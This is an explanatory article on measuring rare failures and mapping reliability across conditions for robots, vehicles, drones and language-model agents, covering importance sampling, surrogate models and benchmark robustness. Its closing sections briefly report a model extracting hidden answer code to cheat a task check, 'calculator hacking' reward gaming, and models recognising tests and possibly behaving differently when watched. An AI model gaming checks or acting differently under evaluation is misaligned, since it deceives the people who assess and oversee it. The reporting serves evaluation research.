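Counting failures works badly when they are rare. At a true failure rate of one in 1,000, a developer needs about 100,000 episodes to see 100 failures. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, had this problem when testing the planner of a commercial self-driving truck. In their simulated scenario, a car cuts in front of the truck while random errors distort the truck's estimate of the car's position. They saw no collisions in 2,000 runs, so the collision rate could still be as high as 0.15%, at 95% confidence.

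The researchers then trained a generative model to produce increasingly dangerous errors, and found nine collisions in 300 runs (3%). Four were unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s², which it physically cannot do. The other five were the planner's failures. A second method, which used reinforcement learning to attack the planner, caused collisions in about 95% of 300 runs, but these collisions were less varied. Neither percentage is the truck's collision rate, because both methods chose errors to cause collisions.

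Importance sampling makes it possible to test dangerous situations more often and still estimate how often failures would occur normally. Each episode i gets a weight wᵢ, the probability of its situation in normal operation divided by its probability in the test. The estimated failure rate is

(1/N) Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ,

where ℓᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success.

A much improved version of the drone might fail almost only in gusts above 11 m/s, which occur in 2% of its flights. A thousand ordinary episodes would include about 20 such flights, so the developer runs half of the thousand in strong gusts instead. Each of these flights has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04, and each of the others has a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. If 25 flights fail, all in strong gusts, the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.04 / 1,000, or 0.1%, even though 2.5% of the test flights failed. One additional failure in weaker gusts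 would nearly triple the estimate, so the method saves effort only if the developer is right about where failures occur.

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, guard against that mistake with a "defensive mixture". They draw a share α of the test episodes from the region where they expect failures and the rest from normal operation, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). This allows them to prove an upper limit on the failure rate:

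Z̄ + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1)).

Here Z̄ is the weighted estimate, V is the variance of the weighted results, W is the largest possible weight, and β is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong.

They tried it on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs and β set to one in a million, the upper limit on the failure rate was 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from plain counting. They estimated the true rate at about 0.0137 from 100 million runs. Plain counting would probably have needed tens of millions of runs to get as close. Both limits would still lead to much the same decision, since failures that occur 1.4% of the time are not very rare. The tighter limit should matter more for rarer failures.

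The weights must come from known probabilities. He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, pick difficult scenarios with a learned risk score, but they use the score only to rank scenarios and record the actual probability of drawing each one.

A developer who needs only a pass or a fail can use a simpler guarantee. If 459 independent runs all succeed, the failure rate is at most 1% with 99% confidence. *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (Curcio, Cao and Caccamo, 2026) sets this standard for simulated balancing and flying tasks. The paper's own policies passed. Policies from standard reinforcement learning methods broke safety limits in about 3% to 54% of scenarios, although their training rewards had levelled off at similar values. A developer who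 retrains and retests after every fail should count the attempts, because if 20 policies each had a failure rate of exactly 1%, the chance that at least one would pass is about 18%.

All these guarantees depend on the test episodes resembling operation. In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) call it a "trivial assumption" that sampled training runs represent those in deployment, but it is likely to be false for a drone that moves to a windier site. DNV, a risk-assessment company whose researcher worked on the quadrotor study, is more careful in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, which says the limit depends on a realistic simulator and the right distribution of operating conditions.

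### Drawing the map

Suppose the invented drone's developer runs 100 simulated flights in each cell, including the one that was missing from training.

| Cell | Successes | 95% interval | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 98 of 100 | 93% to 99.8% | Late arrival |
| Gusty | 85 of 100 | 76% to 91% | Missed target |
| Dark | 90 of 100 | 82% to 95% | Collision |
| Gusty and dark | 60 of 100 | 50% to 70% | Collision |

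A heatmap that shows only the success rate gives the same colour to 18 successes in 20 and 900 in 1,000. Each square should therefore also show the number of episodes and the interval. If the squares are too small for text, a second heatmap can show the interval widths.

Shading can also exaggerate small differences. *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) presents results for a real robot that fits gears together, with 20 trials per cell and darker shading for larger drops in success. One policy fell from 90% to 10% when the camera moved by 2 cm, far too large a drop to be chance. Another fell from 100% to 90%, a difference of two trials. If two failures were distributed at random among 40 trials, both would be in the same group of 20 about half the time.

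Untested cells and cells outside the operating domain each need a distinct mark, such as grey hatching for untested cells. Software that smooths a heatmap can fill an untested cell with the average of its neighbours. The simulated success rate for gusts at night was 60%, but averaging would have given about 88%, and even subtracting the separate losses from gusts and darkness would have given 77%. If a statistical model fills an untested cell, the map should label the value as an estimate.

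A map is also more useful when the reader can look up the episodes behind each square. Gros, Groß and colleagues tested such a tool in *Visual Analysis of Action Policy Behavior* (2025), using a learned policy that drives a car through traffic on a grid. At each position on the road map, four concentric rings show how many crashes occurred there and how many situations were one, two or three steps from a crash. Selecting a position brings up the individual runs, with the car's speed, its chosen action and what happened.

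Half of the 68 students used the full tool, and the other half saw only the recorded paths. When the students classified situations the researchers had chosen, the tool's users did better on most questions, but the differences were not statistically significant. When the students had to find examples of each type themselves, the tool's users gave more correct answers and explained them better, a difference significant at the 99% level. Since the other group also lacked the display of speeds and actions, we cannot tell from the study how much the rings helped.

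The rings show crash counts rather than crash rates, which is a drawback for measuring reliability. A junction can look dangerous simply because the car passes through it often, so the developer should divide the number of crashes at each position by the number of visits to it.

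## Choosing which conditions to test next

Most cells of a large map will stay untested. Even the coarse grid of 6,561 cells would take about 131,000 episodes at 20 per cell. A fast simulator might run that many, but a real robot usually needs a person to set up each trial. A surrogate model, a lightweight statistical model of the policy's results so far, can predict the success rate in the remaining cells and help identify where the next test would be most useful.

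### Predicting an untested cell from its neighbours

A Gaussian process is a common surrogate when tests are few. It assumes that similar conditions give similar results, so a test counts for a lot in nearby cells and for little in distant ones. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, use one to map the performance of a robot arm. A function called the kernel sets how closely the results in two cells x and x′ are related:

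k(x, x′) = s² exp(−Σ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)² / ℓᵢ²).

Here xᵢ is the value of condition i, s² is the variance of the prediction before any tests, and ℓᵢ is the length scale of condition i, the distance over which results stay related. After some tests with results y, the prediction for cell x has the mean and variance

μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σₙ²I)⁻¹ k(x).

The list k(x) holds the kernel values between x and each tested cell, and the matrix K holds the kernel values between every pair of tested cells. I is the identity matrix, and σₙ² is the variance of the chance error in a result. The mean is a weighted sum of the results, and the inverse matrix keeps two tests in nearly the same place from counting double. The variance starts at s² and shrinks as more tests are run nearby. Both y and μ are differences from a starting guess, which the developer adds back at the end.

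Suppose the invented drone's developer starts with a guess of 80% success at every gust speed, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The developer then runs 100 flights in gusts of 8 m/s, and 60 succeed. With a chance error of 4 points and a length scale of 4 m/s, the formulas give these predictions:

| Gust speed | Predicted success | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 80% | 20 points |
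| 8 m/s | 61% | 4 points |
| 10 m/s | 65% | 13 points |
| 12 m/s | 73% | 19 points |

The drone would probably not do better in gusts of 12 m/s than in gusts of 8 m/s. Nothing in the model makes stronger gusts harder, so its predictions move back towards the starting guess as conditions get further from the one tested. A map that showed the 73% without its standard deviation would be misleading.

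Each condition has its own length scale because some conditions affect success more than others. If the length scale for parcel mass is 1 kg, a difference of 1 kg weakens the relation between two cells by 63%. If it is 10 kg, the same difference weakens the relation by only 1%, so a test with one parcel counts almost fully for the other. Software usually chooses the length scales that make the observed results most probable, which gives a rough ranking of the conditions by influence. With few tests, that choice can be badly wrong. A single length scale for a condition also works well only if success changes about equally fast across the condition's whole range. The simulated drone in the army-funded study did well in winds up to 4.5 m/s and much worse at 9 m/s, so no single length scale would suit all wind speeds.

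The plain formulas can also predict a success rate above 100%. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by modelling the logarithm of the odds and converting back to a probability. Computing time also grows with the cube of the number of tests, so the computation takes about a thousand times as long for ten times as many tests. For large simulator studies, an ensemble of small neural networks or a simple regression may be more practical.

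### Rules for picking a test

The simplest rule is to test the cell with the greatest uncertainty, σ(x). If the drone's developer can choose gusts from 0 to 12 m/s in steps of 2 m/s, they would test 0 m/s under this rule, because it is farthest from the existing test. But a cell at the edge of the range has neighbours on only one side, so a test there improves few other predictions.

Alternatively, the developer can pick the test that most reduces the map's total uncertainty. This means calculating what the variance of every cell would be after each possible test, then choosing the test that gives the lowest total variance. In the example, this is the test at 2 m/s, because it also improves the predictions for 0 and 4 m/s. Liao and colleagues weight all cells equally, but a developer who wants a forecast for operation could weight each cell by its operating share.

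Neither rule uses the test results directly. *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models* (2026) points out that the variance of a Gaussian process depends on where the tests took place and not on their outcomes. With fixed length scales, the developer could therefore plan the entire series of tests in advance, and would test a region where the policy always succeeds as densely as one where it begins to fail. Results affect the choice of conditions only when the developer re-estimates the length scales.

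Choosing the test with the greatest expected information does take the predictions into account. One version, Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement (BALD), needs several plausible models, such as an ensemble. It scores each cell by

H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. Suppose four networks all predict 50% success in one cell, while in another two predict 10% and two predict 90%. The average prediction is 50% in both cells, which has an entropy of 1 bit. In the first cell the networks agree that the outcome is a coin toss, so the score is 0. In the second, each network is fairly sure of the outcome, but they contradict one another. The score is 0.53 bits, and a test there will help to show which networks are wrong. The rule thus directs trials towards epistemic uncertainty and away from chance variation.

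None of these rules accounts for some tests taking more effort than others. With a robot arm, moving a block on the table takes seconds, but changing the table's height may take minutes. In *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025) choose among tasks as well as policies. They divide the expected information by 1 + λc, where c is the effort of switching and λ sets how much that effort matters.

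### A comparison on 2,331 real trials

Liao and colleagues tested such rules on π0, a general-purpose robot policy that they had trained further on three tasks: picking up a blue block, setting a cup upright, and taking the lid off a pot and putting a green block inside. They varied three conditions:

| Condition | In training | In the evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Object position | Two opposite quarters of the table | An 11 by 11 grid over the whole table |
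| Table height above a reference level | 1 and 3 inches | 1, 2 and 3 inches |
| Scene camera | Back and right | Back, right and back-right |

Training therefore covered about two ninths of the combinations. The arm could not reach every position, which left 804 combinations for each of the first two tasks and 723 for the third. The team ran all 2,331 on the real robot, at about a minute each. They gave points for partial progress instead of recording a pass or a fail. For the cup, touching the rim earned 1.5 points and setting it upright earned 3.

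The researchers stored the full results, so they could replay many shorter evaluations. Each replay revealed 30 results at random, and then a selection rule chose the remaining 70 one at a time. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process to results chosen entirely at random. In terms of the typical size of the prediction error, the active methods typically matched the best accuracy of random testing with 20 to 40 fewer trials out of 100. They needed 50 to 65 fewer on a measure that also takes into account how realistic the uncertainty estimates are. Their results also varied less from one replay to the next, which matters to a developer who can run only one evaluation.

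The best combination was an ensemble of four networks with BALD, not a Gaussian process. The researchers identified it after comparing several combinations on the same three tasks, so a developer choosing one in advance may save less. Random testing was also competitive. At a minute per trial, the saving is 20 to 40 minutes per task, and time spent changing tables and cameras could offset some of that. A replay does not measure this time because it looks up stored results instantly.

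The team ran each combination only once. The policy had behaved consistently when they repeated some trials, so they assumed that chance had a negligible effect. If they were wrong, the surrogate was partly fitted to chance results, and a single success is compatible with almost any true success rate. An operator also cannot read a probability of success from the map, because it shows average progress.

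### Which conditions mattered to the robot arm

The policy's score depended most on the object's position, slightly less on the camera and least on the table's height. As Liao and colleagues acknowledge, this ranking depends on how much they changed each one. The unfamiliar positions were about 6 inches from familiar ones and the unfamiliar camera was about 2.5 feet away, but the unfamiliar table height differed by only 1 inch. The ranking therefore doesn't show that table height hardly matters in general.

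They also report that the losses from unfamiliar conditions roughly add up. If this were generally true, a developer could test each condition separately and add the losses to predict any combination. Their own scores for the pot task show that effects do not always add. These are averages out of 6 for objects on the left half of the table:

| Table height | Back camera | Right camera |
|---|---|---|
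| 1 inch | 3.43 | 1.00 |
| 3 inches | 4.06 | 3.83 |

Lowering the table reduced performance by 0.63 points with the back camera and 2.83 points with the right camera. Training had included both cameras and an equal number of demonstrations at each height, so a coverage map would have shown the two heights as equally covered.

More training in the worst cells may not be the best way to improve a policy. For two of the tasks, the researchers recorded new demonstrations either in cells where they had seen the policy fail or in cells where the surrogate confidently predicted the lowest scores. Demonstrations at the observed failures helped more in both tasks, although the policy had scored higher in those cells on average before the new training. They raised the mean score for the cup task by 0.61 points out of 3, compared with 0.45 for demonstrations at the predicted failures. In the pot task,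 with the low table and the right camera, neither set raised the score by more than 0.36 points out of 6.

### Concentrating tests near the failure boundary

Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, used a simpler method to choose simulator runs. The task was to pick up an object and place it within 3 cm of a target under eight conditions, including friction, mass, size and the number of obstacles. Kim first used Latin hypercube sampling to spread 20,000 runs across the conditions, half with a Franka arm and half with a UR5e. For the Franka arm, Kim divided the range of each continuous condition into ten bins and kept those with a success rate between 30% and 70%. Kim then ran another 10,000 simulations where the kept ranges overlapped, with extra runs for heavy, slippery objects.

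The arms followed a scripted controller, a program with fixed steps, so the map shows what was difficult for that program, not for a learned policy. Kim works for AgentAI, the company behind ROBOGATE, and so has an interest in showing that robots need this kind of testing.

A logistic regression fitted to the Franka runs predicted failures with an AUC of 0.754 after the first stage and 0.780 after the second. Kim attributes the gain to testing near the boundary, but the number of runs had also doubled, from 10,000 to 20,000. The mix of runs, which affects AUC, had changed too, with success rates of 33.3% in the first stage and 63.9% in the second. A fair comparison would fit one model to these 20,000 runs and another to 20,000 evenly spread runs, then score both on the same new test set. The paper reports an AUC for 20,000 evenly spread runs, but it is the same 0.754 as after the first stage,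 and the list of experiments includes only 10,000 such runs with the Franka arm.

The second stage covered 31.1% of the zone between 30% and 70% success by the paper's measure, less than the roughly 40% Kim expected from sampling the narrowed ranges evenly. One likely reason is that Kim selected the bins one condition at a time. This produces a box, but the real boundary runs diagonally through combinations such as low friction and high mass, so much of the box lies far from it.

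The boundary itself is easy to read. For friction f and mass m in kilograms, Kim's fitted model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.469 + 3.691f − 0.419m − 1.400fm,

where p is the probability of success. Setting p to 50% gives the friction that an object of a given mass needs. It is 0.43 for 0.1 kg and 0.82 for 1 kg, although the paper's text gives 0.62 for the heavier object. The last term means that extra friction helps less when the object is heavy, so here too the effects of two conditions do not simply add.

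An operator would rarely accept 50% success. ROBOGATE requires 92% before deployment, yet Kim suggests a friction limit of 0.49, where overall success crosses 50%. According to the fitted model, a 0.1 kg object would need a friction of about 1.11 to reach 92%. A developer setting a limit should therefore look for the boundary at the required success rate and place the extra tests there.

### One model in two simulators

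Kim also tested seven learned models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. One was NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, which Kim had trained further on data from LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks. It succeeded in 97.65% of attempts in LIBERO, which uses the MuJoCo physics engine, but in none of ROBOGATE's 68 scenarios, which run in NVIDIA's Isaac Sim. Kim concludes that academic benchmarks do not predict readiness for industrial use.

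The difference is far too large to be chance, but a faulty connection between the model and the simulator could also have produced it. All seven models scored 0%, even in the 20 scenarios with ordinary objects, lighting and placement. In *vla-eval*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) found several mismatches that can cause such low scores. GR00T scored 0% in another simulator, SimplerEnv, until they supplied information about the gripper's position that the standard version leaves out. With that and other corrections, it reached 59.7%. A score also falls to 0% if the simulator treats the model's absolute positions as relative movements, because the positions add up and carry the arm off course. The two formats look alike because both consist of seven numbers.

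Kim's set-up could contain errors of this kind. It converts the models' outputs into arm movements with fixed scaling factors, and the paper describes a single camera image although the retrained GR00T takes two. Kim argues that the connection must work because the scripted controller succeeded in all 68 scenarios. Its success shows that the tasks are possible, but not that a learned model receives the right images or that the simulator interprets the model's outputs correctly.

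The paper is also inconsistent about what changed between the two tests. One passage states that the environment, camera, instructions and starting conditions were the same, while another gives different objects, layouts and cameras as the cause. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) reports that, even within one simulator, altering the starting states, the instruction or the number of actions between observations greatly changed some models' scores.

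The result is therefore a good reason to retest a policy in each new simulator, but weak evidence about how well GR00T performs when the simulator changes. A developer who sees 0% in every cell should first check the connection between the policy and the simulator. One way is to take the actions from a successful LIBERO run, replay them in the new simulator, and see whether the arm moves the same way.

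### Mapping everything, finding the boundary or finding the worst case

The best rule for choosing tests depends on the decision the map will support. An operator who wants to know how many deliveries will succeed needs fairly accurate figures in all the common cells. Choosing tests that reduce the total uncertainty, with each cell weighted by its share of operation, suits that purpose.

An operator who wants to set a wind limit needs accuracy mainly where the success rate crosses the required level. Dietrich and colleagues use the "straddle" rule, which picks the cell with the lowest value of

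|μ(x) − 0.5| − κσ(x),

where κ sets how much uncertainty counts. For a required success rate of 90%, the developer would replace 0.5 with 0.9. With κ = 2, a cell with a prediction of 88% and a standard deviation of 2 points scores −0.02, and one with 80% and 10 points scores −0.10. The rule picks the second cell, which could easily lie on either side of the limit. Dietrich and colleagues also choose some tests at random, because the search could otherwise keep refining one stretch of the boundary and miss another.

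Searching for the worst case suits a developer looking for faults to repair or an operator deciding whether to withhold approval. The developer can test the cell with the lowest plausible success rate, μ(x) − κσ(x). *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes finding a failure from finding the most likely failure and from estimating the probability of failure. A dangerous failure may be enough to stop a launch, even if nobody knows how common it is. However, *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) warns that searches for failures tend to converge on a single one, so others may remain undiscovered.

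Moss and colleagues compared rules for these aims on an artificial problem with two separate regions of failure. They gave each method 90 tests and repeated the comparison five times.

| Rule | Share of tests that failed | Relative error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Explore uncertain areas | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| Refine the boundary | 41.1% | 93.7% |
| Sample predicted failures | 70.7% | 21.7% |
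| Use all three in turn | 29.8% | 3.6% |

Refining the boundary alone did badly because it can settle on one failure region and miss the other. Exploration alone gave nearly as good an estimate as the combination, but found far fewer failures for an engineer to study.

The researchers then applied the combined method to a neural network that detects runways for an autonomous cargo aircraft, varying the approach angle and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator. The network missed the runway in 571 of 999 tests, but the estimated failure probability in operation was only 0.58%, because the calculation weights each predicted failure by how likely its angle and distance are. Ordinary sampling would have found about six failures in the same number of tests. This estimate depends on the assumed distribution of approaches and on the surrogate model used in place of the network across the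 whole range of angles and distances.

A developer using a surrogate should therefore keep a separate set of tests to check it. For the drone, this could mean choosing 50 cells at random, running 100 flights in each and leaving the results out of the data used to fit the surrogate. If the surrogate's uncertainty is realistic, about 95% of the 50 results should fall within two standard deviations of its predictions, after allowing for the chance error in each result. Cells chosen by a selection rule are a poor substitute because they cluster in the conditions that the rule favours.

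## Comparing reliability across tasks, including software tasks

The maps so far cover a single task, delivering a parcel. Most agents perform several tasks, and testing each one as thoroughly as the first would multiply the work. A table with a row for each task and a column for each condition can show where existing results might help to fill a gap. For the invented drone, it could look like this after more simulated flights:

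| Task | Calm | Gusty | Dark | Gusty and dark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver to a garden | 98 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Deliver to a flat roof | 95 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 88 of 100 | Not tested |
| Collect a return parcel | 91 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 52 of 100 | Not tested |
| Lower a parcel to a balcony | Not tested | 3 of 3 | Not tested | Not tested |

Each column must mean the same thing in every row, so "gusty" has to cover the same range of gusts for roofs as for gardens.

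Gusts reduce success in all three well-tested tasks, so they would probably make balcony deliveries harder too. The effect of darkness is harder to predict. Darkness lowers success by only 7 or 8 percentage points in the first two tasks but by 39 in collection, because the drone has to find the parcel with its camera. A result from one task is most likely to apply to another when both depend on the same skill.

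Hsiao, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning using a Skill-Based Bayesian Network*, turn this idea into a model that predicts an agent's success on tasks it has never tried. An expert lists the skills each task requires, and the model estimates from past results how well the agent has mastered each one. In their example, an agent crosses an empty grid and opens a locked door but fails when there is a wall. The model infers that the agent cannot get around walls and predicts failure on a grid with both a wall and a door.

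Predicting success is riskier, because an agent that handles walls and doors separately may still fail when the wall hides the door. The researchers used the predictions to choose training tasks, and the resulting policies often did better than those trained by other methods. This is only indirect evidence that the predicted success rates are accurate.

### Partial pooling

The drone has made three balcony deliveries in gusts, all successful. The plain estimate is 100%, but the exact 95% interval runs from about 29% to 100%. The developer could instead ignore these flights and use the average of the other tasks in gusts, which is 70%. Partial pooling gives an estimate between the two. It treats the other tasks as m earlier runs with a success rate of p₀ and adds them to the k successes in n actual runs:

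estimate = (k + m·p₀) / (n + m).

If the information from the other tasks (the prior) counts as much as ten runs with a 70% success rate, the estimate is (3 + 7) / (3 + 10), or 77%. If the prior is right, the true rate has a 95% probability of being between about 52% and 95%. The prior matters less as results accumulate. After 95 successes in 100 balcony flights, the estimate would be 93%.

The weight m depends on how much the tasks differ. In the usual version of the method, a prior equivalent to m runs implies that true success rates vary between tasks with a standard deviation of √(p₀(1 − p₀) / (m + 1)), which is about 14 points for ten runs at 70%. The other three tasks succeeded in 85%, 70% and 55% of gusty flights, a standard deviation of 15 points, so ten is a reasonable weight. But three tasks are too few to measure the variation well, so the developer should try other weights. A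 weight of three gives an estimate of 85%, and a weight of 30 gives 73%.

Pooling gives a misleading estimate when the new task is unlike the others. If all three balcony flights had failed, the estimate would still be 54%, and it would fall to 10% only after 60 failures in a row.

It also misleads when the tasks fall into separate groups. Suppose the drone has nine other tasks, six with a success rate of 95% and three with 20%. The average is 70%, but no task has a rate close to that. If the balcony task belongs to one of these groups, its rate is almost certainly 95% after three successes and almost certainly 20% after three failures. The formula above would give 77% and 54%. The developer should therefore look at the individual rates before averaging them.

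Even when tasks are similar, pooling their results pulls unusually poor ones towards the average. Pooling is therefore better suited to forecasting across many tasks than to setting a safety limit for a single task, which should be based on that task's own runs.

### Choosing pairs of tasks and policies

A developer comparing several policies has another table to fill, with a row for each task and a column for each policy. Anwar and colleagues designed their 2025 rule for such a table. The rule weighs expected information against the effort of switching. Their surrogate predicts the result for every pair of task and policy, and they update it after each run.

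The developer might, for example, run three policies on the garden task before moving the equipment to the roof, even if a roof trial would be slightly more informative. Liao and colleagues note that this work used only one combination of surrogate and selection rule. They compared six combinations, but not for pairs of tasks and policies.

### How reliability compounds in long tasks

A long task can fail at any step. If a trip has ten steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the whole trip succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For 95% of trips to succeed, each step would have to succeed about 99.5% of the time.

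Steps are often not independent. The general rule is to multiply the probability that each step succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Dependence can make the result better or worse than 60%:

- **A shared condition.** Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time in calm air and 91% in gusts, and half of all trips are gusty throughout. The average per step is still 95%, but about 65% of trips succeed, because the failures are concentrated in the gusty ones.
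- **A poor starting position.** A developer who tests steps separately usually starts each from a tidy position. If every step after the first succeeds only 85% of the time from wherever the previous one left the drone, just 22% of trips succeed.
- **A second attempt.** If the drone notices every failed step and can retry it once with the same chance of success, each step succeeds 99.75% of the time and about 98% of trips succeed. This doesn't help with failures that cannot be undone, such as a dropped parcel.

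*LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model that could put a bowl on a stove and could turn the stove on, but consistently failed when given a single instruction to do both. Multiplying the separate success rates would give a badly wrong estimate for the combined task. The developer should therefore test some long tasks from start to finish and log the step at which each attempt fails.

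### High scores that depended on familiar conditions

*LIBERO-PRO* is a harder version of LIBERO, the set of simulated tasks on which GR00T scored 97.65%. LIBERO's test tasks are the same as its training tasks, apart from tiny changes in where objects start. Zhou and colleagues moved objects further, changed their appearance, reworded instructions, altered the surroundings and set new goals. They tested three models with 50 episodes per task.

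Models that scored above 90% on the original tasks fell to nearly zero when objects moved or goals changed. The largest exception was π0.5, which succeeded in 38% of attempts on one group of tasks with moved objects. The models often reached for the place where an object had stood in training, even after the researchers had removed it. One model carried out its usual task when the instruction was a string of random letters.

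*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for five models under five of the changes.

| Model | Original | Camera | Arm's starting pose | Instruction | Light | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 77.1 |
| The same, without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 72.3 |
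| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 34.3 |

The original scores would have been a poor basis for choosing a model. π0-FAST had the lowest score of the five but did best when the camera moved. Some of the changes were large, with the camera up to twice as far away or well round to the side of the scene, although the paper calls the changes "modest".

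The fairly small losses from reworded instructions are misleading, because the models were largely ignoring the instructions. This does no harm as long as each scene has only one usual task. When Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, its success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and models tended to carry out the original task. *LIBERO-PRO* is inconsistent about rewording, describing the models as severely sensitive to it in the introduction and as apparently stable in the results. A developer can find out whether a particular policy follows instructions by changing the goal while leaving the scene the same.

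Fei and colleagues also tested changes in pairs, with 2,000 attempts per pair, and report that the combinations did worse than independent effects would predict. They define effects as independent if the proportional losses multiply. By that definition, the table's figures for a moved camera and a new layout predict a combined success rate of 0.597 × 0.771 / 0.971, or 47%. Adding the two losses would give 40%. A result below 47% therefore counts as an extra difficulty in their analysis, but it could still fit Liao and colleagues' rough rule that losses add.

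Training a model on more than 20,000 successful runs under changed conditions raised its success rate from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a changed starting pose. Later models have handled changed starting poses better. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success with them and 87.8% on *LIBERO-Plus* overall, compared with 98.2% on the original tasks. The model still has trouble with new camera positions and large rearrangements of objects.

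### Language-model agents

A language-model agent also follows a learned policy. It turns the text it receives into replies and calls to tools, such as a booking system or a web browser. Its simulator imitates users, tools and websites, often with a second language model playing the user. A cell might be "refund request in Hindi while the payment system is slow".

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, argue that researchers are treating the fragility of these agents as a new problem when robotics already has methods for it. They sort the differences between testing and use into four kinds:

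| What differs | For a robot | For a language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | A noisy or partly blocked camera | Typing errors, other languages, irrelevant text |
| Actions | Motors that respond late or inexactly | Several tools with similar or identical names |
| Responses of the world | Friction or mass unlike the simulator's | Time-outs and incomplete replies from tools |
| Reward | A score that misses part of the real goal | A score that ignores delays and fees |

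They illustrate the first kind with results from an earlier study of tool use in several languages. The figures are error rates in per cent.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0 | 40.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 |

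The models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in a field in the user's language when the tool accepted only English. Granite made the fewest errors in English and GPT-5 the fewest in Chinese, so the better choice depends on the users' language. All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese. Igbo is presumably much rarer in their training data, so a coverage map would probably have wrongly predicted more errors in Igbo.

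These models are no longer the newest, but *AgentRobustBench* (2026), which tests agents with noisy text, misleading tool descriptions and unreliable tools, found a "large and uneven" gap that did not reliably close as models grew.

Software tasks also need a strict definition of success. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on them, the result depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. A program that checks only the final answer would record this attempt as a success.

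### Imitated users and real ones

According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), simulated websites and applications often leave out delays, interface changes and the behaviour of real users. One remedy is to improve the simulation, as *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) attempts with more realistic user personas. Another is to start from what real users wrote.

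In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took the second approach at OpenAI. They cut off real ChatGPT conversations after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A grading model then labelled misbehaviour in the replies. After each release, the researchers graded real conversations in the same way and compared the rates. Across three releases and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

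That correlation arises partly because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation gave the closer estimate in 8 of 11 cases.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", a way of gaining reward without properly doing the task. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that did not behave realistically. With a perfect environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Using real messages had therefore largely solved the problem of imitating users, at least for a single reply,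 but imitating tools remained a problem.

### When the agent recognises a test

A language model may infer from the text it receives that it is being tested, and behave differently as a result. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

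Those 96% of results can still be right, because a model can consider the possibility that it is in a test and reject it, or believe it and act as it would anyway. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that one also needs to know in which direction, and by how much, recognising a test changes behaviour.

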